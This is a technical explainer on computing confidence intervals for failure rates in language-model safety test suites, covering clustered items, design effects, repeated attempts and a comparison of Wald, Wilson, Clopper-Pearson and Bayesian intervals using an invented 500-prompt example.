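# Confidence intervals for failure rates in test suites with correlated items

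## What a failure rate on a test suite estimates

A test suite for a language model is a collection of prompts or tasks that developers and outside evaluators use to measure how often the model does something it should not do, such as explaining how to commit a crime or deleting files it should have left alone. Each prompt or task is an item, and each run of the model on an item is an attempt. A person or a program labels every attempt as a failure or a non-failure. The result is a failure count and a rate, such as 10 failures on 500 prompts, or 2%.

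The count could have come out differently. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. The people who built the suite could also have written 500 other prompts. A confidence interval gives a range of failure rates consistent with the count. The calculation is mostly easy. It is harder to decide which failure rate the interval should estimate, and the correct width depends on that decision.

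The binomial model is the simplest way to describe a failure count. It assumes that each of n attempts fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, like tosses of a biased coin. The number of failures then has mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number of failures by n gives the observed rate. Its standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 2% and n = 500, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points ("points" from here on).

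A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the whole exercise, produces a range containing the true rate at least 95% of the time. The procedure's coverage is the share of repetitions in which the range contains the true rate. Any single interval either contains the true rate or doesn't. A nominal 95% procedure can have coverage far below 95% when its assumptions fail. Coverage also depends on whether a repetition means running the same 500 prompts again or writing 500 new ones.

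Test writers also usually create items in groups. They fill a template with different names and places, ask several questions about one passage, take a batch of tasks from one software repository, or have another model generate prompts in bulk. Items with a common origin form a cluster, and their outcomes tend to agree. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two items from the same cluster. It is 0 when outcomes within a cluster are no more alike than outcomes from different clusters, and 1 when all items in a cluster have the same outcome.

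### A suite of 500 prompts

All the calculations use one invented data set. The suite has 500 prompts, made from 50 templates with 10 variants each. Three models each attempt every prompt once. Every label is assumed to be correct, although automated judges make errors that shift the count.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in template 1 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Failures in template 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
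| Failures in template 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Failures in template 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures in template 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures in templates 6 to 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 500 | 10 | 22 | 0 |
| Observed failure rate | 2.0% | 4.4% | 0% |

Models A and B both fail on 8 of the prompts, 4 in template 1 and 4 in template 2. Only A fails on another 2, and only B fails on another 14.

Model A's 10 failures are clustered, with four or more in each of two templates. If the failures were distributed at random over the 500 prompts, the probability that even one template would have four or more would be less than one in a thousand.

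### Three rates behind one percentage

Model A's 2% may estimate the failure rate on these exact 500 prompts, which is the share of runs that would fail if someone repeated the same prompts many times with the same settings. It may also estimate the failure rate on new prompts that the same authors would produce by writing more templates and filling them in. Or a reader may take it for the failure rate in use, on the requests people send to the model after release.

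The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in *New Report*, a February 2026 page that introduces its publication AI 800-3. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in a benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. They require different calculations. In NIST's data, from 22 language models on three benchmarks, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

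Readers usually want more than the first quantity. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, discusses a model that answers 430 of 500 questions and remarks that "we almost never care about those particular items". This is about right, though a developer who reruns a fixed list of known attacks after every update does care about those particular items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two other exceptions: a driving test whose questions are public and a set of important open problems.

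### The same prompts, run again

The narrowest quantity to estimate is the average failure probability of the 500 prompts, which are held fixed. Each prompt i has its own failure probability pᵢ, which may be zero for most prompts and high for a few. Only the model's sampling varies between repetitions, and each attempt uses fresh random draws, so the attempts are independent given the prompts.

This can look wrong for a suite in which the variants of template 1 plainly fail together. They fail together because their probabilities are alike, and those probabilities are fixed features of the suite. A bag may hold a cluster of coins from one crooked mint, but the tosses remain independent once the coins are on the table. So correlation between items drops out of the calculation entirely, and it makes no difference to the spread between reruns whether the risky prompts share a template or lie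 scattered over forty. (Independence can still fail for technical reasons, for instance if one random seed steers many prompts in step or an outage hits half of a run.)

What does change is the binomial formula. The count is now a sum of 500 coin tosses with unequal coins, and its variance is the sum of the separate variances pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Write p̄ for the average probability. Because the sum of the squares pᵢ² equals np̄² plus the sum of the squared deviations (pᵢ − p̄)², the variance of the count becomes

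np̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)².

The first term is the binomial variance. The second can only lower it, and is zero when all the probabilities are equal. *Generalized Stability Approach for Regularized Graphical Models* (2016), a statistics paper on a different problem, uses the same decomposition and calls it well known. The result still surprises people because they expect a mixture of safe and dangerous prompts to make the count vary more.

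Suppose 20 of the 500 prompts each fail half the time and the other 480 never fail. The average failure rate is 2%, as observed for model A. Each of the 20 prompts contributes 0.25 to the variance of the failure count and the others contribute nothing, so the variance is 5 and the standard error of the rate is √5/500, or 0.45 percentage points. The binomial formula gives a variance of 9.8 and a standard error of 0.63 points. The difference between the variances, 4.8, is the sum of the squared deviations of the prompts' failure probabilities from the average: 20 × 0.48² + 480 × 0.02².

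Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, proved that the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a binomial count, keeps its coverage for the average of unequal probabilities if the attempts are independent and the confidence level is at least 50%. The smaller variance alone does not prove this. They also corrected several papers that had claimed the same for one-sided limits. The lower limit after exactly one failure is slightly too high, which with 500 items reduces the guaranteed coverage from 95% to about 94.9%, a negligible difference in practice. The upper limit after zero failures, which is the one needed for model C's result, requires no correction. Not every exact interval keeps its coverage when the probabilities are unequal, and Sterne's can fall short with two items.

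The ordinary interval is wider than it needs to be for the failure rate on these exact prompts. In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the intervals from the simple average are much wider than those from a method that uses several attempts per question.

### Why one attempt per prompt hides the difference

An evaluator cannot estimate the smaller standard error from model A's results with only one attempt per prompt. Each outcome is a 0 or a 1, so for a given number of prompts, the sample variance depends only on the number of failures. Ten failures on 500 prompts give the same sample variance whether those ten prompts always fail or usually pass and happened to fail this time.

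Three quite different suites all have an average failure rate of 2%. Running every prompt a second time would tell them apart:

| Failure probabilities | Standard error, same prompts, one attempt | Prompts expected to give one failure and one pass in two attempts | Prompts expected to fail twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 prompts at 2% | 0.63 points | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| 20 at 50%, 480 at zero | 0.45 points | 10 | 5 |
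| 10 at 100%, 490 at zero | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the last row every rerun gives exactly 10 failures, and there is no uncertainty left about these prompts at all.

Two attempts per prompt are enough for an unbiased estimate of the average within-prompt variance (half the share of prompts with mixed outcomes), but the estimate is rough when few prompts ever fail. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises estimating such components from earlier data with many attempts per question. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) suggests that fewer may be enough. It fits a flexible distribution to the per-item success rates of one fixed system, and its estimates from 5 trials per task track those from 80. When attempts are repeated, the outcome of each one is worth keeping. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each and estimated the noise between runs from the five total scores and from the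 question-level outcomes. Both estimates were right on average, but the one from total scores had about 500 times the variance.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured within-prompt randomness in safety tests by running four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word; at zero, it never does. A judge model labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single attempt matched the majority label of all 20 attempts in 92.5% of cases. When compared with the majority label of the five seeds at the same temperature, a single attempt matched in 98.7% of cases at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

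The agreement figures are slightly inflated because the single attempt is one of the votes in the majority it has to match. Pooling four temperatures also mixes four slightly different systems. Even at temperature zero, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, changed label across the five seeds, compared with 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. Larsen gives rounding differences in batched computation on graphics processors as the likely reason; Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical texts for only 17.6% of prompts. Some of the label changes came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen prompts whose five responses were byte-identical. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a survey of this literature, criticizes evaluation pipelines for often treating language models as deterministic functions, and Larsen's results suggest that the models are not quite deterministic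 even at the setting meant to make them so.

The instability also varied widely across requests. Larsen's keyword search tagged 112 requests as copyright-related, and for 89.3% of them, fewer than 16 of 20 attempts agreed on a label. This was true of none of the 15 requests about self-harm. The pattern resembles the worked case above, with a small group of prompts whose results often change between attempts and a large group whose results hardly ever do. The study doesn't show whether models much larger than 12 billion parameters behave the same way.

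Larsen concludes that single-attempt testing misclassifies about 7.5% of prompts. That is a fair statement about prompts, but the error in the failure *rate* may be much smaller, because labels can err in both directions and a single attempt gives an unbiased estimate of a prompt's failure probability. Majority voting can give a worse estimate. If 25 prompts each fail 40% of the time and another 475 never fail, the failure rate per attempt is 2%, but a majority vote over many attempts at each prompt would report zero. It is safer to compute the share of unsafe responses for each prompt and then average the shares over prompts, which is how *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) defines its unsafe rate.

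### New prompts from the same source

Most claims reach past the suite. Miller's way of making this exact is to suppose that the questions are a random draw from a "super-population", which he describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain account of Miller's paper, calls it the "question universe". The score on a question splits into two parts, s = x + ε. Here x is the average score the model would get on that question over endless attempts, and ε is the luck of the one attempt. For failures, x is simply pᵢ. With one attempt on each of n independently drawn questions, the variance of the average score is

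(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where Var(x) measures how much questions differ from each other and E[σ²] is the average variance of ε within a question. Wang calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance.

If the worked case with 20 undecided prompts represents the whole population, Var(x) is 0.0096 and E[σ²] is 0.0100. Their sum is 0.0196, which equals the binomial variance for one item, 0.02 × 0.98. They match because drawing a prompt at random and running it once is a single trial with a 2% chance of failure, however the failure probabilities are spread across prompts. So the binomial standard error of 0.63 points, which is too large for the exact prompts, is right for new prompts drawn one by one. NIST likewise says that the simple average's intervals are valid for generalized accuracy.

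Rerunning the suite cannot show the first part, because the questions stay the same. Some benchmark builders still base their error bars only on the spread of scores between runs. Wang calls this incorrect for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks. In the extreme row of the table above, ten prompts always fail and the score doesn't vary between runs, yet 500 fresh prompts might well contain six or fourteen such prompts.

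One can object that a few people wrote the questions rather than sampling them from a population. The super-population is a modelling device, and it is most convincing when a real source, such as a template author or a generator, could keep producing items. For a hand-picked list of favourite attacks, it is hard to say what the next item would look like, so an interval for "similar prompts" is vague too. Anthropic argues that a new test with the same spread of difficulty should generally lead to the same conclusions. That is reasonable to want from a result, even if the population is partly imaginary.

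Correlation comes back in at this point, because the suite in the running example did not draw its prompts one by one. It drew 50 templates. Suppose the 20 undecided prompts are distributed in line with model A's failures: 8 in template 1, 8 in template 2, and 2 each in templates 4 and 5. Suppose further that the authors' future templates resemble these 50, so that 4% of them have 8 undecided prompts, another 4% have 2, and the rest have none. A template then yields 0.2 failures on average, with a variance of 0.74. Of that, 0.64 comes from which kind of template turns up and only 0.10 from the model's randomness. Fifty templates give a variance of 37, or a standard error of 1.2 points for the rate. That is nearly twice the binomial figure, from the same 2% and the same 500 prompts. (The ratio of the two variances, 37 to 9.8, is the design effect.)

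An intermediate claim would cover only further variants of these same 50 templates. The templates are then fixed, only the fillings vary, and the same assumptions give 0.51 points. Anyone making a claim about "prompts produced in the same way" therefore has to specify which steps would be repeated.

Confidence intervals that ignore correlation between items can fail badly on real data. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants, to estimate a model's score on the full pool. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the pool score 99% of the time. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the intervals were just as wide but contained it 51% of the time. The experiment measured a small mathematics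 model's success rate, which is far from the 2% failure rate of a safety suite, but the same mechanism applies because variants of a template mostly repeat the information in the first one.

### What repeated attempts can reduce

If the evaluator makes K attempts on every prompt and averages the results, the within-prompt part of the variance shrinks to E[σ²]/K, while Var(x) does not change. For the invented probabilities above, the standard errors in percentage points are as follows.

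| Attempts per prompt | These exact prompts | New prompts, drawn one by one | New templates, ten prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 1.14 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.44 | 1.13 |

Repeating the same prompts can make the estimated failure rate on those prompts as precise as needed, but it barely improves the estimate for new templates. Running each of the 500 prompts ten times takes 5,000 runs and leaves a standard error of 1.14 points for new templates. Using 5,000 runs on 500 templates with ten prompts each would reduce it to 0.38 points.

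The balance between variance across items and variance across repeated attempts differs from suite to suite. Miller considers a case where question difficulty is uniform between 0 and 1. A second attempt at each question cuts the variance by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), Messing found that differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Repeating each call three times gave intervals with too little coverage at the smallest budgets, and it was better to add items first, then vary the prompt wording once the items ran out. Wang studied differences between pairs of models on coding and mathematics tests and usually found more noise within questions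 than between them, which favours repetition. Those findings concern correctness, and Wang leaves open whether they apply to other kinds of test.

Ten attempts on each of 500 prompts should not be treated as 5,000 independent results. Miller warns against this because attempts on the same question form a cluster, so the standard error should be computed from each prompt's average. Lowering the temperature until the model stops varying changes the system under test, and it may only shift the variance into differences between prompts, which repeated attempts cannot reduce. Miller gives the example of a true/false test where the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. At temperature zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1,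 the average score also changes, from 2/3 to 3/4. An evaluator should test at temperature zero if the model will run at temperature zero.

### The rate in use

The suite in the running example weights its 50 templates equally, but users don't send requests in equal proportions. Model A failed on 4 of the 10 prompts in template 1. If one in five requests in a deployment resembled that template and failed as often, those requests alone would add 8 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If one in 100,000 did, they would add 0.0004 percentage points. Model A's 10 failures on 500 prompts are equally compatible with both cases.

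The failure rate also depends on the model's settings. Latif and colleagues ran Qwen3, a family of open models whose visible reasoning can be switched on and off, on identical prompts in both modes. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8% for the version with 1.7 billion parameters. Results from one mode are therefore weak evidence about a product that ships with the other, and the same applies to system prompts and tools.

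Users also try again when a model refuses. If a user tries each prompt five times, the share of prompts with at least one failure differs across the three suites that average 2%. It would be 9.6% when all 500 prompts fail at 2%, 3.9% when 20 fail half the time, and 2% when 10 always fail. Larsen looked at the 454 pairs of prompt and model that had produced full compliance at least once in 20 attempts, and found that the median expected number of attempts to get a compliant answer was two. This selection excludes pairs that never complied, so the median does not describe a typical request.

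Agents are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment by Princeton scholars on another NIST draft, cites a growing body of field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark results and their outcomes in deployment. The scholars describe their own findings as preliminary; these come from 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs.

A confidence interval can't correct for a test suite that misrepresents real use. It accounts for the chance variation in drawing items from a source, but not for the error from using the wrong source. Adding more prompts of the same kind narrows the interval around the suite's own average, which makes it more likely to exclude the failure rate users will encounter. Correcting the mismatch requires a random sample of real requests or, failing that, a defensible estimate of how often each kind of prompt occurs in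 use, with which to reweight the templates.

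## Intervals for independent items

This section assumes that each of the 500 prompts is an independent draw from one source, so that the binomial model holds. The assumption is false for the running example, where failures cluster by template, and an interval for new templates has to be wider than any of those below. But the wider intervals build on these simpler ones. Even when items are independent, the formula most people learn first works worst when failures are rare.

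Here x is the number of failures, n is the number of items, and p̂ = x/n is the observed failure rate. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), 95% of values lie within z = 1.96 standard deviations of the mean.

### The textbook interval

The Wald interval adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For model A, this gives 2% ± 1.23 points, or 0.77% to 3.23%. The interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, list Miller's paper and the report on Meta's Llama 3 models among recent works that use or recommend this interval.

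This interval's weakness is that its standard error is computed from the observed rate. When a suite happens to produce few failures, the estimate and the standard error are both too small, so the interval is too low and too short. If the true rate is 1% and the suite has 100 items, the probability of seeing no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval is the single point 0%, which excludes the true rate. With one to five failures the interval contains 1%, and with six or more, which almost never happens, it lies above 1%. The coverage of this "95%" interval is therefore about 63%. For model C, which had no failures on 500 prompts, the formula also gives 0% to 0%. With one, two or three failures on 500 prompts, the lower limit is negative.

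The problem is milder at model A's scale. With 500 items and a true rate of 2%, the Wald interval has 92.8% coverage. The whole interval lies below the true rate in 6.5% of suites and above it in only 0.7%, so nearly all the errors still make the model look safer than it is.

A larger suite does not reliably improve coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage at a true rate of 0.5% and found that it climbs to 94.5% as the suite grows to 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because one failure in 591 items gives an upper limit just above 0.5%, while one failure in 592 gives an upper limit just below it. Exactly one failure occurs about 15% of the time, and at 592 items the interval misses the true rate in all of those cases.

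Textbooks usually add a condition, for example that the expected numbers of failures and non-failures both be at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues point out that nobody can check such a condition, since it depends on the unknown failure rate. They also proved that requiring at least 10 isn't enough, because the worst-case coverage is still no better than 92.6%, even in very large suites.

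### Wilson: keep every rate that a test does not reject

A better interval comes from using a hypothesis test to check, for each candidate rate p₀ between 0 and 1, whether the observed count is compatible with p₀. The interval consists of the candidates that the test does not reject. Statisticians call this inverting the test.

The Wilson interval inverts the score test, which measures the distance between the observed rate and the candidate in standard errors:

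(p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The test rejects p₀ when this number is above 1.96 or below −1.96. It uses the standard error that would hold if p₀ were the true rate, whereas the Wald interval uses the standard error at p̂ for every candidate. For example, if model A's true rate were 3.5%, the standard error would be 0.82 points and the observed 2% would lie 1.8 standard errors below 3.5%, so the test does not reject 3.5%. The Wald interval uses the smaller standard error of 0.63 points, which makes the same gap 2.4 standard errors, so it excludes 3.5%.

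To find the two ends of the interval, set the squared distance equal to z². This gives a quadratic equation in p₀,

(n + z²)p₀² − (2np̂ + z²)p₀ + np̂² = 0,

whose solutions are the Wilson limits:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For model A, the interval runs from 1.09% to 3.64%, so it is no longer symmetric about 2%. Its midpoint is (x + z²/2)/(n + z²), which is 2.37% for model A. This is the failure rate one would get after adding z² = 3.84 imaginary items, half of them failures. The interval has a positive width even when no item fails.

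Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, turned this into a recipe simple enough for an introductory course. Since z²/2 is close to 2, add two failures and two non-failures to the data and then use the Wald formula. The general version sets ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (x + z²/2)/ñ, and the interval is

p̃ ± z√(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ).

It has the same midpoint as Wilson's interval and is never shorter. For model A, it runs from 1.04% to 3.69%.

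### Clopper-Pearson: two exact tests

The score test still uses a normal approximation. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, works with the binomial probabilities themselves, and people therefore call it exact. It inverts two tests, one for each end. The lower limit is the rate at which x or more failures would have a probability of exactly 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have that probability:

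P(X ≥ x) = 0.025 at the lower limit, and P(X ≤ x) = 0.025 at the upper limit.

Model A had 10 failures. A true failure rate of 0.96% would produce 10 or more failures in 2.5% of suites, and a true rate of 3.65% would produce 10 or fewer in 2.5% of suites, so the interval is 0.96% to 3.65%.

These rates are quantiles of beta distributions, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, so they can be computed without trial and error. If each item gets a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and fails when its number is below p, then at least x items fail exactly when the x-th smallest number is below p. The x-th smallest of n such numbers follows the distribution Beta(x, n − x + 1), so the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of that distribution. By the same argument, the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). For model A, the distributions are Beta(10, 491) and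 Beta(11, 490). When x = 0 the lower limit is 0, and when x = n the upper limit is 1. Most statistical software has a beta quantile function, and SciPy, a Python library, provides both this interval and Wilson's directly.

### Bayesian intervals and the mid-p variant

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the data. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the updated distribution after x failures on n items is Beta(x + a, n − x + b). Its middle 95% is a credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the prior. This probability statement does not apply to a confidence interval computed from a single test, but one can still judge credible intervals by their coverage.

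The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally plausible. For model A, it gives Beta(11, 491) and an interval from 1.10% to 3.64%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1, and gives Beta(10.5, 490.5) and an interval from 1.03% to 3.52%. By convention, the lower Jeffreys limit is 0 when no failure occurs. In a comment published with the paper by Brown and colleagues, Ghosh gives a theoretical reason for preferring the Jeffreys prior. When only one parameter is unknown, it is the only prior whose one-sided limits also behave as confidence limits to a first approximation, apart from complications with counts.

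The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval, and Brown and colleagues explain it as a corrected version of that interval. The two are connected through the mid-p interval, which uses the same two tail tests as Clopper-Pearson but counts only half the probability of the observed count. Its upper limit solves P(X < x) + ½P(X = x) = 0.025, and its lower limit solves P(X > x) + ½P(X = x) = 0.025. For model A, the mid-p interval is 1.02% to 3.54%, very close to the Jeffreys interval.

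| Interval for 10 failures on 500 items | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.77% | 3.23% | 2.45 |
| Wilson | 1.09% | 3.64% | 2.55 |
| Agresti-Coull | 1.04% | 3.69% | 2.65 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.96% | 3.65% | 2.68 |
| Mid-p | 1.02% | 3.54% | 2.52 |
| Jeffreys | 1.03% | 3.52% | 2.49 |
| Uniform prior | 1.10% | 3.64% | 2.54 |

The Wald interval stands apart from the rest. Its width is unremarkable, but it sits too low at both ends.

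### Why no interval has exactly 95% coverage

A suite of n items can produce only n + 1 different failure counts, so any fixed method has only n + 1 intervals to give out. The coverage at a true rate p is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain p:

C(p) = Σ I(x, p) · P(X = x),

where I(x, p) is 1 if the interval for x failures contains p and 0 otherwise. As p moves, the binomial probabilities change smoothly, so the coverage drifts. When p crosses the end of one of the intervals, a count enters or leaves the sum and the coverage jumps. Park and Leemis (2019), in *Ensemble confidence intervals for binomial proportions*, use this to explain why no method can have 95% coverage at every rate. Between jumps the coverage has to follow one of a fixed set of curves, each the probability of a run of consecutive counts, and none of these stays level at 95%. A method could only reach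 exactly 95% by adding artificial randomness to the limits.

The same lumpiness makes Clopper-Pearson conservative, meaning that its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate and usually higher. Each of its two tests may reject the true rate at most 2.5% of the time. With 500 items and a true rate of 2%, the probability of three or fewer failures is 0.98%. Including four would raise it to 2.81%, so one test rejects only at three or fewer. The other rejects only at 18 or more, which has a probability of 1.34%, because including 17 would raise it to 2.57%. The interval therefore excludes the true rate in 2.3% of suites, although the design allows 5%. With 500 items and a true rate below 0.74%, even zero failures has a probability above 2.5%, so one of the tests never rejects the true rate and coverage is at least 97.5%.

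Coverage is a finite sum, so calculating it for the rates that matter in a safety suite requires no simulation. The results for 500 independent items follow.

| True failure rate | Wald | Wilson | Agresti-Coull | Clopper-Pearson | Jeffreys | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 63.2% | 92.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 92.0% |
| 0.5% | 91.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
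| 1% | 87.1% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 98.0% | 92.9% | 96.2% |
| 2% | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 94.6% | 96.4% |

A slightly different rate or suite size can move a figure by several points, so small differences between the columns matter little. However, Wald also performs poorly at other rates, and Clopper-Pearson coverage never falls below 95% at any rate.

Wilson's interval can also have low coverage, but at true failure rates closer to zero. For large suites, Agresti and Coull put its lowest coverage at 83.8%, and Brown and colleagues locate this dip near a true rate of 0.1765/n. For 500 items, that is 0.035%, or about one failure in 2,800 attempts. At that rate, the suite usually has no failures and the interval contains the true rate, but a single failure puts the lower limit above it. The interval then errs on the side of caution by overstating the failure rate of a very safe model.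 Brown and colleagues propose replacing the lower limits for the smallest failure counts, which lowers the limit for one failure on 500 items from 0.035% to 0.010%.

### What the simulations show

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods for language-model evaluation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 data sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions), or 80,000 data sets in all. They computed intervals on every data set at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

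At 100 questions, the nominal 95% CLT intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the data many times with replacement and uses the spread of the results, also had too little coverage. It has the same problem with zero failures, because resampling data without failures never produces a failure. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to the nominal level even in small samples. Clopper-Pearson had enough coverage but was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

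The 92.5% is close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull found earlier for the Wald interval with 100 items, averaging the exact coverage over all true rates from 0 to 1. They found averages of 95.1% for Wilson, 95.3% for mid-p and 96.5% for Clopper-Pearson.

These averages are a poor guide to coverage at low failure rates. When every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, only about 2 of 100 simulated models have a true failure rate below 2%. Most have rates between 10% and 90%, where the Wald interval does fairly well, so the average hides poor coverage at low rates, such as 63% at a true rate of 1%. Bowyer and colleagues also tested other spreads of true rates, including one centred near 17%, and fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. A 95% success rate is a 5% failure rate, which is still more than twice model A's.

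Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, tested intervals for text classifiers on 10 to 250 independent texts, also with true success rates only up to 95%. Wald and the simple bootstrap were again the least accurate. These findings broadly carry over to rare failures, where the Wald interval gets even worse, but the ranking among the better methods may change. For example, Agresti and Coull report that the Wilson interval's coverage at 100 items falls below 90% for only 0.2% of all possible rates, but those rates are right next to 0 and 1, and a very safe model's failure rate is also close to 0.

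### Guaranteed or average coverage

Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% interval must have at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, or about 95% on average over the problems in which people use the method. Agresti and Coull argue that most practitioners have the average in mind, and that it is wrong to treat Clopper-Pearson as the gold standard. At 100 items, Wilson's coverage is closer to 95% than Clopper-Pearson's for 96% of all rates. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative". They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 items. For more than 40, they recommend Agresti-Coull, mainly because it is the easiest to present.

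Several of the statisticians who commented on that paper objected. Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Corcoran and Mehta rejected the premise that too much coverage is as bad as too little. They looked at two other exact intervals, which are less conservative than Clopper-Pearson but whose coverage still never falls below 95%. With 25 items, both were on average shorter than Wilson's interval when the true rate was below 10%, so guaranteeing coverage may not require a wider interval at low failure rates. Brown and colleagues also mention that better exact methods than Clopper-Pearson exist. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that practitioners still widely use exact intervals despite the criticism.

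The choice of interval should depend on its purpose. A developer who tells a regulator or a customer that the failure rate is below some figure is making a claim about one model with a fixed, unknown true rate. Good average coverage across models doesn't help if coverage is low at this model's rate. A safety bound therefore needs guaranteed coverage, and Clopper-Pearson suits it better than the shorter exact intervals do. Those intervals are shorter because they divide the 5% error unevenly between the two ends, so they control the total error but not the error at the upper end. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit falls below the true rate at most 2.5% of the time. Mattner and Tasto proved that the two-sided interval also keeps its coverage when the prompts have unequal failure probabilities. If only the upper limit matters, the developer can allot the whole 5% to that end, which lowers model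 A's limit from 3.65% to 3.37%.

For general estimates, such as a table of failure rates for 20 models or a chart that tracks one model over many versions, average coverage is the better standard. Nobody acts on a single limit, and intervals that are systematically too wide hide information. Wilson's interval is a good default here. It has a closed formula, and Agresti and Coull, in their comment on the later paper, prefer it for statistical practice over their own simplification. The Jeffreys interval is about as good on average, but its upper limit is lower. With 500 items and a true rate of 1%, the whole Jeffreys interval falls below the true rate in 4.0% of suites, compared with 0.7% for Wilson's.

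The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson upper limits hardly differ when the failure rate is low. On 500 items, Wilson's upper limit is higher with up to four failures and less than 0.01 percentage points lower with model A's ten. Model A's lower limits differ more, at 1.09% for Wilson and 0.96% for Clopper-Pearson. For model A, the choice between the two methods matters far less than the assumption that prompts are independent. The design effect of nearly 4 in the earlier example of new templates would roughly double the width of every interval in the table.

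## Finding related items and measuring their correlation

The design effect of nearly 4 in the new-template example came from assumptions about how future templates would behave. With real results, an evaluator has to decide which items form clusters, then estimate how strongly outcomes within a cluster agree.

### Deciding which items belong together

The best way to find related items is to check the records of how the suite was built. The evaluator lists the items and adds a column for each kind of origin they might share: template, source text, software repository, paraphrase family, seed prompt (a prompt from which others are derived), and the person or model that wrote the item. Two items with the same entry in any column may belong to the same cluster. The evaluator should group the items before anyone looks at the results, because groups chosen to put failures together will show correlation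 even in random data.

Items in published tests cluster in many ways. In the reading tests DROP and RACE-H, several questions are about the same passage, and in MGSM each mathematics problem appears in ten languages. For *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules, about 44 per rule. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of models that yield to users' false medical claims, had people check 48 items for each of ten medical questions and treated each question as a cluster. Anglin treats texts by the same author as a cluster.

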